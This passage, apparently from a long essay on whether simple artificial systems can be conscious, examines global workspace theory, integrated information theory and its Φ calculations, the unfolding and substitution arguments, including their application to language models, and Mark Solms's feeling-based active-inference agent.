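The argument is valid, but the third premise has very little evidence behind it. Herzog and colleagues describe their small networks as ones to which "one would not like to assign consciousness", which accurately reports what most people think. But Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that there are no agreed cases of consciousness or its absence among small networks. They use this against theorists who accept conscious networks, because where these theorists say consciousness begins must then be arbitrary. The lack of agreed cases counts equally against anyone who claims to know that the six units feel nothing.

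A theorist can therefore deny the third premise and accept that the device has experience. Shevlin thinks there are two major objections to this. The first is that people tend to give moral standing to anything they believe is conscious, and they will find it hard to give any to a simple robot. This may be a reason to hope that the device feels nothing, but it isn't evidence that it feels nothing. The second objection is more serious. On one view, the purpose of a theory of consciousness is to organise what we already believe about which things are conscious, so a theory is worse if it contradicts those beliefs. That seems right for beliefs about people and dogs, but our beliefs about small devices are a less useful check because we formed them without ever finding out whether any of them was correct.

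A theorist can also deny the second premise by saying that the device doesn't really have the mechanism. Shevlin imagines a video camera connected to a computer that models its surroundings, with a monitoring unit that records which state the model is in. A higher-order theorist can reply that the monitor's records aren't thoughts, and could say the same about the two monitors in the six-unit network. But the theorist must then explain what makes something a thought, and an engineer might be able to build another simple device that meets that definition. Workspace theorists are in a weaker position because they introduced the term "global workspace" themselves, so they can't appeal to an older understanding of it, as higher-order theorists can with the ordinary word "thought".

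Finally, the theorist can accept the conclusion and apply the theory only to people, where it distinguishes conscious brain states from unconscious ones. Shevlin replies that if the mechanism produces consciousness in people but not in simple robots, consciousness must also depend on something that people have and the theory leaves out.

Engineers could also build much more convincing examples than a network of six units. *Google could build a conscious AI in three months*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that Google could quickly make a system that would count as conscious under the leading theories, and that Microsoft could have done so in 1990. Its author doubts both claims as stated but thinks something close to them is true. The system would have modules for memory, perception, movement and so on, all connected to a shared store, or workspace. It would still count as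 a workspace if the modules worked badly, because the theories set no standard of competence.

A commenter objected that some of these theories identify the brain activity that accompanies experience in people but include no claim that the same pattern would produce experience elsewhere. The commenter also estimated that fewer than a thousand neurons, and very probably a hundred or fewer, could satisfy all the theories on a minimal reading. The author answered that theorists who would refuse to call such a system conscious generally don't say what it is missing. They may well be right, but unless they give a reason, their judgment deserves no more weight than anyone else's.

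### How much of the human workspace does it take?

A workspace theorist has to decide which features of the human workspace matter before saying what the six-unit network is missing. Shevlin calls this the specificity problem in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021). Animals and machines are unlikely to reproduce human architecture exactly, so we can't apply a theory of human consciousness to them until we decide how close the match has to be.

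De Weerd (2024), in *A credence-based theory-heavy approach to non-human consciousness*, illustrates the problem with two remarks by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, the best-known advocate of workspace theory. Dehaene says in one that consciousness is "just brain-wide information sharing", and in the other that the capacity to report is a key feature of a conscious state. The six-unit network shares information across all its units but can't report anything. Experiments on healthy adults don't show which remark to apply to the network, because healthy adults have both brain-wide information sharing and the capacity to report.

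The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whom de Weerd quotes, describes this as a trade-off. There is good evidence that a complete human workspace is enough for experience, but only people have one. Loosening the requirements lets more systems qualify but weakens the evidence that meeting them is enough for experience, and very little evidence remains once they are loose enough to include the six-unit network.

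*The specificity problem*, a blog post about Shevlin's paper, summarises the four responses he distinguishes. Conservatives require most or all of the features that the theory attributes to people. This excludes the six-unit network, which has no speech, planning or memory of its past, but it also excludes nearly all animals, and Shevlin notes that few people now favour it. Someone who has lost their speech after a stroke can also still feel pain, so speech can't be necessary. A conservative who drops speech from the list has to say which other features aren't necessary, and could end up requiring little more than the six-unit network has.

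Liberals, at the other extreme, count as conscious any system that works in the general way the theory describes. They have to include the six-unit network and, as Shevlin points out, a group of computers that use the Network Time Protocol to keep their clocks in step. Doerig and colleagues add the human immune system, which they think also has a kind of workspace structure. Many people are willing to be liberal about living things but not about machines. Workspace theory gives them no reason to treat the two differently, since it concerns the routes that signals take, not whether the parts are alive. A biological naturalist like Seth has such a reason, but it comes from another theory.

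Incrementalists say that consciousness comes in degrees, so the six-unit network might have a tiny amount. A commenter on *The specificity problem* compares this to cleaning a saucepan. A pan with twelve molecules of rancid fat in it is extremely clean, and nobody needs to decide when it stopped being dirty. But we know that a cleaner pan has less fat in it, and could in principle count the molecules. If we instead count how many features of a human workspace a device has, we learn how closely it resembles one, but not whether a partial resemblance brings a faint experience or none at all.

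Incrementalists would need an account of how experience changes as a workspace gets smaller. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, complains that workspace theorists don't have one. Like Roelofs, she rules out borderline cases, though she accepts that experiences can be more or less rich. If she is right, the six-unit network has either a very sparse experience or none.

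Rejectionists think the question has no answer. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that if workspace theory is true, there is no fact about whether other animals are conscious. If the same holds for the six-unit network, then once we have said which units affect which others, there is nothing more to discover about whether it feels anything. Black, in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy*, replies that the same argument would mean there is no fact about human consciousness either. That would be a lot to accept just to dismiss a question about the network. Shevlin also rejects Carruthers's view, though he admits that he has no adequate reply to it.

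Shevlin proposes starting with abilities that seem to depend on consciousness in people, such as quickly reversing a learned association, and looking for a workspace or something similar only in systems that have them. The six-unit network can't learn, so we wouldn't check it for a workspace. This is a sensible way to decide what to study first, but as Shevlin says of such tests, a system that fails them may still be conscious.

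De Weerd suggests that theorists can keep several versions of a theory, from strict to loose, and use each to raise or lower the probability that a system is conscious. For example, someone who thinks there is a one per cent chance that bare information sharing is enough for consciousness would give the six-unit network at least a one per cent chance of having experience. Giving a probability is more honest than answering yes or no. But the human evidence fits the strict and loose versions equally well, so it can't justify the one per cent figure. De Weerd accepts that setting such numbers remains a problem.

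### Requirements added afterwards

Herzog and colleagues object to the obvious way of excluding small networks, which is to require a large number of neurons. They describe a row of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its immediate neighbours, and see no reason to think that it could produce consciousness any better than a row of three. Doerig and colleagues similarly note that millions of neurons that all do the same thing behave like a single neuron.

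It is more plausible to require complexity, but Herzog and colleagues found a way to meet that requirement with nine neurons. A measure that Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman published in 1998 favours clusters of neurons that have many internal states and only loose connections to the rest of the network. Herzog and colleagues imagine three clusters of three neurons, in which each neuron can be in any of 2<sup>*p*</sup> states. A string of *p* ones and zeros describes each state. The neurons in a cluster take a majority vote on the first digit, which takes 100 milliseconds. The vote on the second digit takes 50 milliseconds, and each later vote takes half as long as the one before. The total time is

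100 + 50 + 25 + … + 200/2<sup>*p*</sup> = 200(1 − 1/2<sup>*p*</sup>) milliseconds,

which is less than 200 however large *p* is. On paper, the nine neurons can therefore have as many states as anyone likes. Real neurons couldn't keep up, because the eighth vote would have to take less than a thousandth of a second, which is roughly how long a single nerve impulse lasts. But that is a limit on living cells, and nothing in the measure itself rules out faster artificial ones.

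Adding other requirements doesn't do much to exclude small networks either. Herzog and colleagues say a modeller can add attention with one extra input from a second group of cells, which may be very small. If the requirement is cognition, a pocket calculator could meet it, since it finds the square root of two faster than most people can. Shevlin suggests including general intelligence or other broad abilities in the criteria, and applying the criteria to the whole system. This would exclude the six-unit network, but only because he would choose the criteria partly to exclude such cases.

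Albantakis objects to additions of this kind. She says it is unscientific to add a minimum size, a complexity threshold or a restriction to living things if doing so explains nothing further and only serves to avoid an uncomfortable result. In her view, any principled theory implies that some simplest possible system is conscious, and theorists should accept this. She works on integrated information theory, whose supporters already accept that some very small systems are conscious, so this advice is easier for her to follow than for a workspace theorist, though that doesn't make it wrong.

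A size threshold can be justified, however, if it follows from a theory rather than being chosen to exclude unwanted cases. Astronomers say that a ball of gas needs about eight per cent of the Sun's mass to become a star because they have calculated that, below that mass, its centre never gets hot enough to keep fusing ordinary hydrogen. A workspace theorist would similarly need to show that something relevant to experience happens in a workspace with a million units but can't happen in one with six. Herzog and colleagues would presumably welcome this, since they think that recurrence and complexity are important but that something has to be added to them, and they offer their argument as a benchmark for future theories.

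Some theorists have tried to add something that would explain experience. Albantakis discusses one such attempt, the Conscious Turing Machine, which is a deliberately simple mathematical model of a workspace by Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum. Its parts communicate in a rich inner language called Brainish, which is supposed to contribute to the feeling of consciousness. Brainish is at least the right kind of addition, but the Blums have yet to work it out in detail, so we can't tell whether the six-unit network could use it.

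Defenders of workspace theory can answer that it was never meant to state everything a conscious system needs. *Hard criteria for theories of consciousness?*, a post on the same blog as *The specificity problem*, argues that workspace and higher-order theories are meant to supplement neuroscience and explain why systems like brains are conscious, so it is unfair to judge them without the rest of the brain. As Albantakis herself notes, Dehaene and his co-authors wrote in 1998 that their simple model was not a complete description of a conscious workspace.

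This is a good defence, but it limits the theory's scope. Turning a key starts a car only if the lock is connected to a working engine. Similarly, broadcasting might make the difference between seeing an arrow and missing it only because the rest of the brain does work that the theory takes for granted. The six-unit network would then be no objection to the theory, but we also couldn't use the theory to determine whether the network or a bacterium has experience.

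Workspace theorists have sometimes made broader claims. Schwitzgebel notes that in 2017 Dehaene and two collaborators argued that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious. One collaborator was Hakwan Lau, perhaps the leading scientific defender of higher-order theory. Albantakis says that they defined consciousness functionally and left open whether such a machine would have experience in Nagel's sense. Even so, someone who applies the theory to cars can't dismiss the six-unit network merely because it isn't a human brain.

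*Against the search for a general theory of consciousness* argues that no such theory is attainable, and that researchers should instead look for a variety of markers in different kinds of system. If that is right, Albantakis can't fault workspace theorists for failing to identify the simplest conscious system, but those theorists can't claim to have shown that six units are too few.

In *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, Khadangi (2026) conjectures that a physical process is a minimal subject of experience exactly when it inherits the consequences of distinctions it makes itself. The process has to continue without a break, the distinctions have to limit what it can do later, and nothing else can take over the consequences. These conditions include no minimum size or complexity, so a simple adaptive system that met them would count as a subject. Khadangi tested part of the theory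 on language models but says the experiments provide no evidence that the models are conscious.

The six-unit network comes fairly close to meeting these conditions for a few ticks, because its response to the flash stops it from responding to the bell. But once the light store switches off, the flash has no further effect. If each flash permanently weakened one of its connections, the network would more plausibly be a subject in Khadangi's sense. It is hard to believe, though, that a device that felt nothing when new could begin to feel something because its connections had weakened.

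## Can a mathematical measure stand in for a definition?

People can argue at length about whether a device meets Khadangi's conditions or has what workspace theorists mean by a workspace. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi originated, replaces this argument with a calculation. Someone with a complete wiring diagram of a few logic gates can work out whether, according to the theory, the gates have experience and how much they have. The amount is Φ (the Greek letter phi), which is never negative. Wilber gave no unit for interiority, so a quantity that applied to both gates and brains would be an advance.

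### From experience to wiring

Most theorists start with the brain and look for whatever accompanies experience, but Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, start with experience itself. They list five axioms, features that they think every experience has, and match each with a postulate, a condition that a physical system must meet to have experience.

| Axiom | Experience | Physical system |
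|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic existence | It exists for itself, whatever an observer thinks | Its present state must constrain its own earlier and later states |
| Composition | It has structure, as when someone sees a book, a colour and a blue book | Groups of its parts, as well as single parts, must have effects within it |
| Information | It is one specific way and so differs from other experiences | Its causes and effects must form one specific pattern |
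| Integration | It is unified | Nobody can split the pattern into independent parts without loss |
| Exclusion | It has definite contents and a definite speed | One set of parts, on one timescale, must have the pattern that is hardest to split |

Tononi and Koch illustrate integration with the word "HONEYMOON" in the middle of a blank page. Someone who sees it has a single experience of the whole word, rather than one experience of "HONEY" and another of "MOON". They infer that whatever has the experience can't consist of two halves that have no effect on each other.

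The theory then identifies an experience with the pattern of causes and effects in a system that meets all five postulates. Φ is the quantity of the experience, and the shape of the pattern is its quality, so the experiences of red and blue are patterns with different shapes.

Each of these steps is open to doubt. The axioms come from human introspection. As Schwitzgebel argued, we can't learn from introspection whether a feature is essential to experience or only universal in people. The undifferentiated experience that Roelofs ascribes to electrons would violate the composition axiom, and introspection can't rule it out. Tononi and Koch themselves leave open whether their axioms are valid and complete. It is also unclear why a feature of an experience must be a feature of the system that has it. For example, a melody sounds continuous even when the recording is a series of separate numbers.

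Finally, even if every experience requires an integrated system, some integrated systems may have no experience, just as ordinary fires need oxygen but oxygen is often present without a fire. The theory can be extended from human beings to logic gates only because it claims that experience and integrated cause and effect are the same thing.

### Two pairs of units

To find Φ, a researcher works out how a system's present state limits what its previous state could have been and what its next state could be. For example, an XOR gate comes on when exactly one of its two inputs is on, so if it is off, its inputs a moment ago were either both on or both off. The researcher does this for every unit and every group of units, then tries different cuts, each of which removes the influence of one part of the system on the rest, and checks how much the pattern of limits changes. Φ measures the change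 from the cut that alters the pattern least, so it is zero if some cut makes no difference.

Tononi and Koch calculate Φ for three connected gates and get 1.92 for one state. Even that calculation is long. A much simpler measure, similar to those in the theory's early versions, shows the main idea, though it isn't the current Φ and can give different numbers. It takes the information a system's present state carries about its next state and subtracts the information each part carries about its own next state.

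Suppose two units, A and B, are each either on or off, and all four combined states are equally likely. At each tick, A copies B's last state and B copies A's. Anyone who knows the present state of the pair knows its next state exactly. This picks out one of four possibilities, which is worth 2 bits, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. But someone who sees only A learns nothing about A's next state, because that depends on B. A carries 0 bits about its own future, and so does B. The integration is therefore

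2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits.

Now suppose an engineer rewires the units so that each copies itself. The present state of the pair still fixes its next state, so the pair still carries 2 bits. But A's present state now fixes A's next state, which is worth 1 bit, and the same is true of B. The integration is

2 − (1 + 1) = 0 bits.

Both pairs store the same amount of information, but only the pair whose members copy each other carries any of it as a whole. The diodes in the camera chip have no integration because they don't affect one another.

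### Photodiodes and conversations

According to Tononi and Koch, a light-sensitive circuit with just one sensor and one memory element, which they call a photodiode, can have a tiny amount of experience. It makes only one distinction, which they describe as "this rather than not this". They don't think it experiences light or dark as we do, because our experience of darkness includes the absence of colours, shapes, thoughts and much else that the circuit can't distinguish. They compare its experience to the heat in matter one degree above absolute zero, which is there although nobody would call the matter warm.

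The two elements must affect each other. In a feedforward network, signals pass from one layer to the next and never return, so Φ is zero however large the network is. This makes the thermostat an awkward case. In a simple one, a metal strip bends and moves a switch, but the switch affects the strip only through the heater and the air in the room. If there is any integration here under the theory, it may belong to the heated room rather than to the thermostat.

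The exclusion postulate determines which of several overlapping systems has an experience, a question that caused trouble for panpsychists and for other measures of consciousness. Two people who are talking affect each other, so the pair has a Φ above zero. But each brain contains a set of neurons with a far higher Φ, and under the theory only the set with the highest Φ among overlapping sets has an experience. Each person therefore has an experience, but the pair doesn't. Tononi and Koch give a small-scale example in which five groups of units each have a Φ of 0.19 and the system they form together has only 0.03, so the theory attributes experiences to the five groups but not to the larger system.

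Tononi and Koch accept an odd consequence of the rule. If engineers could connect two brains so closely that the combined Φ exceeded that of either brain, both people's minds would disappear and one new mind would replace them. Likewise, a pair of gates with some experience of its own would lose it once an engineer wired the pair into a circuit with a higher Φ. This is hard to reconcile with the first axiom, because whether the pair has an experience then depends on what lies outside it. A supporter can say that the pair is no longer a separate thing, but the two gates may still be copying each other exactly as before.

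### A grid of gates

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that a system can have an enormous Φ while doing nothing remotely intelligent. He can accept that a photodiode has a tiny amount of consciousness, but he rejects integrated information theory's implication that a simple device could be far more conscious than any person.

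He used an early version of Φ. It is calculated by randomising one part of a system, measuring how unpredictable this makes the other part's next state, doing the same in the opposite direction and adding the two results. The pair of units that copy each other scores 1 + 1 = 2 bits on this measure too.

Aaronson's example multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed table called a Vandermonde matrix. In the smallest case there are two units, and each can hold any whole number from 0 to 4. At every step, the first unit changes to the sum of the two numbers, and the second to the first number plus twice the second. The sums wrap round at 5, as the hours on a clock do at 12, so 3 and 4 become 2 and 1. If the first number is random and the second is fixed, the second unit's next value is equally likely to be any of the five. This gives log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 2.3 bits, from the first unit to the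 second, and the same amount in the other direction. The total is about 4.6 bits, more than twice the score of the copying pair.

The score grows without limit as the system gets larger. With *n* units that can each hold *p* values, where *p* is a large enough prime number, Aaronson builds a slightly modified system for which

Φ = (*n*/2) log<sub>2</sub> *p*,

which is half of all the information the system can hold. With about a hundred trillion units, he says, this would exceed any plausible upper limit for the human brain. Engineers use the same kind of arithmetic to correct errors on CDs and DVDs.

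Aaronson argues that a network of XOR gates could have a very large Φ even if each gate had only a few wires, as in a real machine. The gates would be connected as an expander graph, a network in which each gate connects to only a few others but any sizeable group of gates connects to a still larger group. Three wires per gate can be enough. He is entirely confident that such a network would not be conscious.

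Tononi replied with a 14-page essay and accepted the result. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson reports that Tononi went further and said that even an ordinary square grid of XOR gates is conscious. A grid of a million gates has a thousand rows of a thousand, so cutting it down the middle means cutting about a thousand links. Its Φ grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates, so a large enough grid can have an arbitrarily high Φ. If the million gates are in a single line, cutting one link splits them in two, so the line's Φ stays tiny however long it is.

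Tononi thinks that scientists should test a theory against facts rather than common sense, which once led people to believe that the Sun goes round the Earth. Aaronson answers that facts can override common sense only when people agree on what they are measuring. If he built a thermometer that showed boiling water to be colder than ice, people would throw it away rather than hail a discovery about heat, because part of what they mean by "hot" is something that boiling water is and ice isn't. He thinks that part of what people mean by "conscious" is likewise something that they have and a wall lacks.

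This argument would work well against a theory that denied experience to people, but it is less decisive about the grid, because panpsychists have never agreed that walls and gates clearly lack experience.

Aaronson also points out an inconsistency in how Tononi treats the evidence. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, but people who lose it remain conscious. Tononi counts it as a success that IIT can explain this, because the cerebellum consists of modules that work largely independently. But Aaronson asks how we know that the cerebellum doesn't have a separate consciousness of its own, if we mustn't assume that a grid is unconscious.

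Tononi has a partial answer to this. The theory implies that the cerebellum contributes little to a person's experience, and patients who lose it do report little change. But they can't report whether the cerebellum felt anything by itself, so this evidence supports the theory's claims about people without settling its claims about isolated tissue or isolated gates.

Tononi also asks us to look at a blank wall. We see at once that some places on it are to the left of others, or close together, and he argues that some physical mechanism must have a matching structure, as a grid does. This may help to explain what part of the visual cortex does when a person looks at a wall, but it doesn't show that a grid outside a brain sees anything. Aaronson adds that a rope also looks structured, since its points are ordered from one end to the other, yet the theory assigns almost no consciousness to a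 line of gates.

### Two networks with the same behaviour

Another objection concerns testing. Suppose a device reports whether the number of flashes so far is odd or even. An engineer can build it with a loop that combines each new flash with the device's last answer. For a run of ten flashes, the engineer can instead use ten stages in a row, each combining the next flash with the previous stage's answer. This second design gives the same reports without a loop.

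Engineers can also convert much larger networks with loops into feedforward ones, though the feedforward version usually needs many more units. Tononi and Koch give an example of a network with loops that has a Φ of 0.76 and a feedforward network with the same inputs and outputs that has a Φ of zero. They conclude that a feedforward machine could in principle behave exactly like a person and experience nothing.

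In 2019, Doerig and colleagues turned this into the unfolding argument, which Hoel (2026) recounts in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*. Scientists find out what people experience from their behaviour, such as what they say or which button they press. The two networks always behave the same way, so no such test can confirm a theory's claim that one has experience and the other doesn't.

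Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel later made the argument more general. They distinguish what a theory predicts about a system's experience from its inner workings and what an experimenter infers from its behaviour. Suppose a person says "I see an arrow". The experimenter infers an experience of an arrow, and a theorist who has examined the person's brain predicts the same. If a lookup table that lists the right response to every input replaces the person, the experimenter hears the same words and makes the same inference, but the theorist predicts no experience. If such a substitution is always possible, the theory's predictions and the experimenter's inferences will disagree every time, and Kleiner and Hoel count the theory as false before anyone does an experiment.

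A theorist can avoid this by basing predictions only on behaviour, but then the prediction and the inference can never disagree, so no experiment could count against the theory. Hoel calls such theories trivial. He thinks most existing theories face this dilemma, including workspace and higher-order theories, because a different program can produce the same behaviour without a workspace or thoughts about thoughts.

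Supporters of IIT deny that reports are equally good evidence in every system. Tononi and Koch want to begin with their own experience, then test other healthy people, then monkeys that can give similar reports, and only then move to unfamiliar cases. I know I was conscious when I said I saw the arrow, and other people are built much as I am, but I have no such reason to trust a lookup table's report. Albantakis likewise says that theories of consciousness can be validated only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it. Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, argue more broadly that scientists can give an objective account of something subjective, and needn't restrict themselves to behaviour and brain activity.

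I think this answers the charge that the theory is entirely untestable. Scientists accept other theories with some untestable consequences, as long as enough of the rest are testable. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post by a functionalist who sees little merit in IIT, finds this the strongest part of a published reply to Doerig and colleagues.

But *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) challenges the appeal to one's own experience with a thought experiment about Tononi. Someone secretly replaces his neurons one at a time with digital devices that send the same signals. His behaviour doesn't change, but by his own theory his Φ falls almost to nothing. The replacement would still insist that his own consciousness is the one thing he can't doubt. Shanahan points out that people don't work out their Φ before they say they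 are conscious, so a high Φ plays no part in producing the claim. The original and the replacement make the same claim for the same kind of reason, yet the theory implies that only the original is right.

Shanahan adds that functionalists, who think that experience depends on how a system is organised, have a similar difficulty, because people don't inspect their brain's organisation either. His story therefore doesn't show that IIT is false, but it does show that we can't use a system's claim to know its own experience to confirm that IIT correctly identifies which systems have experience.

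### From substitution to language models

Hoel's paper, first posted in December 2025, applies the substitution argument to large language models. A deployed model's connections don't change during use, so its responses are a fixed function of the text it receives. Hoel argues that this puts it very close to a feedforward network or lookup table that would give the same responses, and that no theory worth having could imply that the lookup table is conscious. A theory implying that the model is conscious would then be either false or trivial. He concludes that no scientific theory could imply that present language models are conscious, and therefore that they aren't.

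For the last step, Hoel explicitly assumes that a sound scientific theory of consciousness can be found. Without that assumption, a system might have experiences that no testable theory could identify. The paper is better evidence about what scientists could establish than about what a language model feels.

If the argument works, it should apply even more easily to simple devices. A thermostat with three states hardly differs from a table with three rows. Hoel makes an exception for systems that keep learning, because a fixed network can't stand in for one whose connections keep changing. But the changing connections are part of the system's state, and someone could in principle list a learning device's response to every possible history of inputs up to a certain length. Such a list wouldn't be learning anything. Hoel has to show why the difference between learning and not learning matters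 to experience if the difference between having loops and not having them doesn't.

### The charge of pseudoscience

Researchers have tested some of IIT's claims about people. One method is to stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response. Tononi and Koch report that in conscious people the response is widespread and varied. In deep sleep and under several anaesthetics, it either stays local or spreads in a simple, repetitive pattern. Researchers can express the difference as a single number by measuring how hard the recording is to compress, and the number was high in every conscious person they had tested.

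But that number isn't Φ. Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of units. Six on-off units have 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, possible states, but the 302 neurons of a small roundworm, treated as on-off units, would have more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A rival theorist could also expect a conscious brain to respond in a complex way, so the result doesn't favour IIT alone.

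Tononi and Koch make a more distinctive prediction that a silent neuron still contributes to experience if it could have fired, because its silence affects the rest of the system. If a drug prevents the neuron from firing, its contribution ends even though its activity hasn't changed. Workspace theorists have no obvious reason to expect this, since a silent neuron broadcasts nothing. Albantakis says researchers are now testing the prediction.

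The best-known test compared the predictions of IIT and global workspace theory. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance which results would count against them, and the researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people who were looking at images. The first results appeared in the summer of 2023. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the full report, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, in *Nature* in April 2025, with Tononi, Koch and Dehaene among the authors. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed. IIT's supporters had expected activity in areas at the back of the brain to stay synchronized while a person saw an image, and workspace theorists had expected a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the image disappeared. The researchers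 found neither pattern. IIT's supporters complained that the analysis had included too many irrelevant recording sites.

In September 2023, between the first results and the full report, more than a hundred academics signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. As Zimmer (2025) reported in *The New York Times*, they argued that the experiment hadn't tested the theory's fundamental parts, and that a theory on which even plants might be slightly conscious was about much more than brains. They said they had a duty to protect the public from misinformation. Hoel took his doctorate with Tononi and has since written about the theory's failures, but he defended it in *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, a post on The Intrinsic Perspective. He objected to a large panel of experts settling the question.

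In March 2025, Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues set out the critics' case more fully in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, published in *Nature Neuroscience*. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, which said that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact" and blamed the attack on a crisis among researchers who think that consciousness is a matter of computation. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) tried to draw some useful lessons from the quarrel in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*.

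Albantakis describes a distinction between "weak" IIT, which is about which kinds of brain activity go with experience, and "strong" IIT, which identifies experience with integrated cause and effect wherever it occurs. The experiment with 256 people bears on the weak version, and IIT's poor results there show that the theory is testable in at least some respects. But the critics were right that this experiment barely tests the strong version, which is the only one that applies to a photodiode. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, February 2026) presents a plan to extend the tests to monkeys and mice, which are still far more complex than a pair of gates.

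### What the number can settle

IIT at least gives a clearer answer than workspace theory about the six-unit network described earlier. The network's two monitors receive signals from the stores but send nothing back. Under Tononi and Koch's rules, a unit belongs to a system only if it both affects the rest of the system and is affected by it. The monitors therefore contribute nothing, and any experience belongs to some or all of the other four units, where signals travel in loops. A higher-order theorist might think that the monitors are what makes the network conscious. It is some progress that the two sides can disagree about a specific device and give specific reasons, but the device would behave the same way whichever side was right.

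The answer also depends on the version of the measure. Suppose that A copies itself and B copies A. The present state of the pair carries 1 bit about the next state, and A alone carries that bit, so the simplified measure gives 1 − (1 + 0) = 0. Aaronson's version gives 1, because it counts influence in either direction and changing A changes B. Tononi and Koch's rules also give 0, since B never affects A. Data from people would be a poor way to choose between the formulas, because human brains are full of loops and would probably score highly on either. A computer can calculate the value of a chosen formula for any small enough set of gates, but we can compare such a value, or a rough substitute for it, with reports of experience only in people.

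## Can a simple artificial agent be shown to feel?

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, begins with feeling, whereas integrated information theorists begin with the unity and structure of experience. He thinks that states such as hunger, pain and relief are the most basic kind of experience, and that a fairly simple program could have them. Solms and his colleagues are trying to build such a program, and in their paper they discuss how anyone could tell whether they had succeeded. Because they wrote the program and can inspect every number in it, any remaining disagreement about whether it feels anything can't be due to hidden parts.

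### Three needs in a small world

The program is an agent, meaning that it takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. To "survive", it has to keep three needs within limits. In PRISM's *Mark Solms* (2025), a podcast interview, Solms explains that the agent moves around a grid containing the resources it needs, which change places over four seasons. It can climb a hill to find out which season it is. *Sophisticated Learning* (Hodson, Bassett and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version that foraged on a ten-by-ten grid.

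Other software simulates the agent's surroundings and body. At each time step, this software sends the agent only a short list of sensor readings, and the agent sends back only an action.

The readings and actions together form a Markov blanket, a boundary that separates the inside of a system from everything outside it. The inside and outside can affect each other only through the blanket. Suppose the water level in the agent's simulated body is really 3, but the sensor reports 5. To predict the agent's estimate of its water level, an observer needs to know how the agent works and which readings and actions have passed through the blanket. Learning that the true level is 3 wouldn't improve the prediction.

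The agent's body is therefore outside the blanket, just as the grid is. Solms and colleagues think people are in a similar position, because a brain learns about the stomach only through nerve signals. The agent has to rely on what they call beliefs, in the technical sense of sets of probabilities. For example, it might assign a probability of 0.7 to its water being low.

### Looking for water or climbing the hill

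The agent compares possible plans by their expected free energy and picks the plan with the lowest value. Solms told PRISM that free energy is, very roughly, average prediction error, and that expected free energy is the same quantity worked out for the future. As *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) explains, it combines two considerations in one number. A plan does well if it is likely to bring about what the agent needs, and also if it is likely to teach the agent something. In a simplified form,

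expected free energy = expected surprise − expected information gain.

"Surprise" here depends on the agent's preferences, which the designers write as probabilities, as though the agent expected to get what it needs. An outcome with probability *p* has a surprise of log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits, so unwanted outcomes are more surprising.

Suppose an agent needs only water, which is in one of four places depending on the season, and the agent doesn't know the season. Its designers have assigned a probability of 0.9 to finding water and 0.1 to not finding it. Finding water therefore has a surprise of 0.15 bits, and not finding it has a surprise of 3.32 bits. The agent can try one of the four places or climb a hill, where it won't find water but can see which season it is.

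| Plan | Expected surprise | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Try one place at random | 2.53 | 0.81 | 1.72 |
| Climb the hill | 3.32 | 2.00 | 1.32 |
| Go to the right place, once the season is known | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Climbing the hill is better than guessing at random because the agent gains 2 bits of information by learning the season. Once it knows the season, it would learn nothing more by climbing again, so it goes to the water.

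The real agent has to manage three needs at once. It works out which is most pressing, given the others and the opportunities nearby, and adjusts its confidence in its plans for meeting that need as events unfold. It handles the other two with fixed routines until one becomes more pressing.

According to *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), if there is no uncertainty about the hidden causes of what the agent observes, this method reduces to conventional ones such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Uncertainty is therefore the main difference between Solms's agent and an ordinary game-playing program. But in the example, the uncertainty is just the number 2, and a person can do the whole calculation on paper.

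### Why Solms starts with feeling

Solms's main evidence comes from the upper brainstem, which contains a network called the reticular activating system. He told PRISM that damage to as little as two cubic millimetres there can put a person in a coma. Many scientists compare this network to a television's power supply, which the set needs but which doesn't affect the programmes. Solms disagrees, because cats without a cortex still respond emotionally, and children born without one giggle when tickled and howl when hurt. Electrical stimulation of the brainstem can also produce intense emotions.

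Solms admits that a sceptic could call the children's responses reflexes. The stimulation experiments don't fully rule this out, because patients who can describe their emotions have a cortex as well as a brainstem. But together these findings make it plausible that feeling depends on evolutionarily old parts of the brain and doesn't need much intelligence.

Solms and colleagues explain what feeling is for by imagining animals trapped in a burning building. Breathing usually keeps their blood gases in balance automatically, but the reflex is not enough in smoky air. An animal that registers whether it is getting more or less oxygen can try different escape routes and change course before it dies. Needs also compete with one another, so someone giving a long lecture may not notice a full bladder until the end, when they can do something about it.

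They conclude that a feeling is a state with three features. It has valence, meaning it is good or bad for the animal. It differs in quality from other feelings, as thirst differs from sleepiness. It also takes priority over needs that the animal doesn't currently feel. They think that a system with such states must have experiences, because a feeling must be felt.

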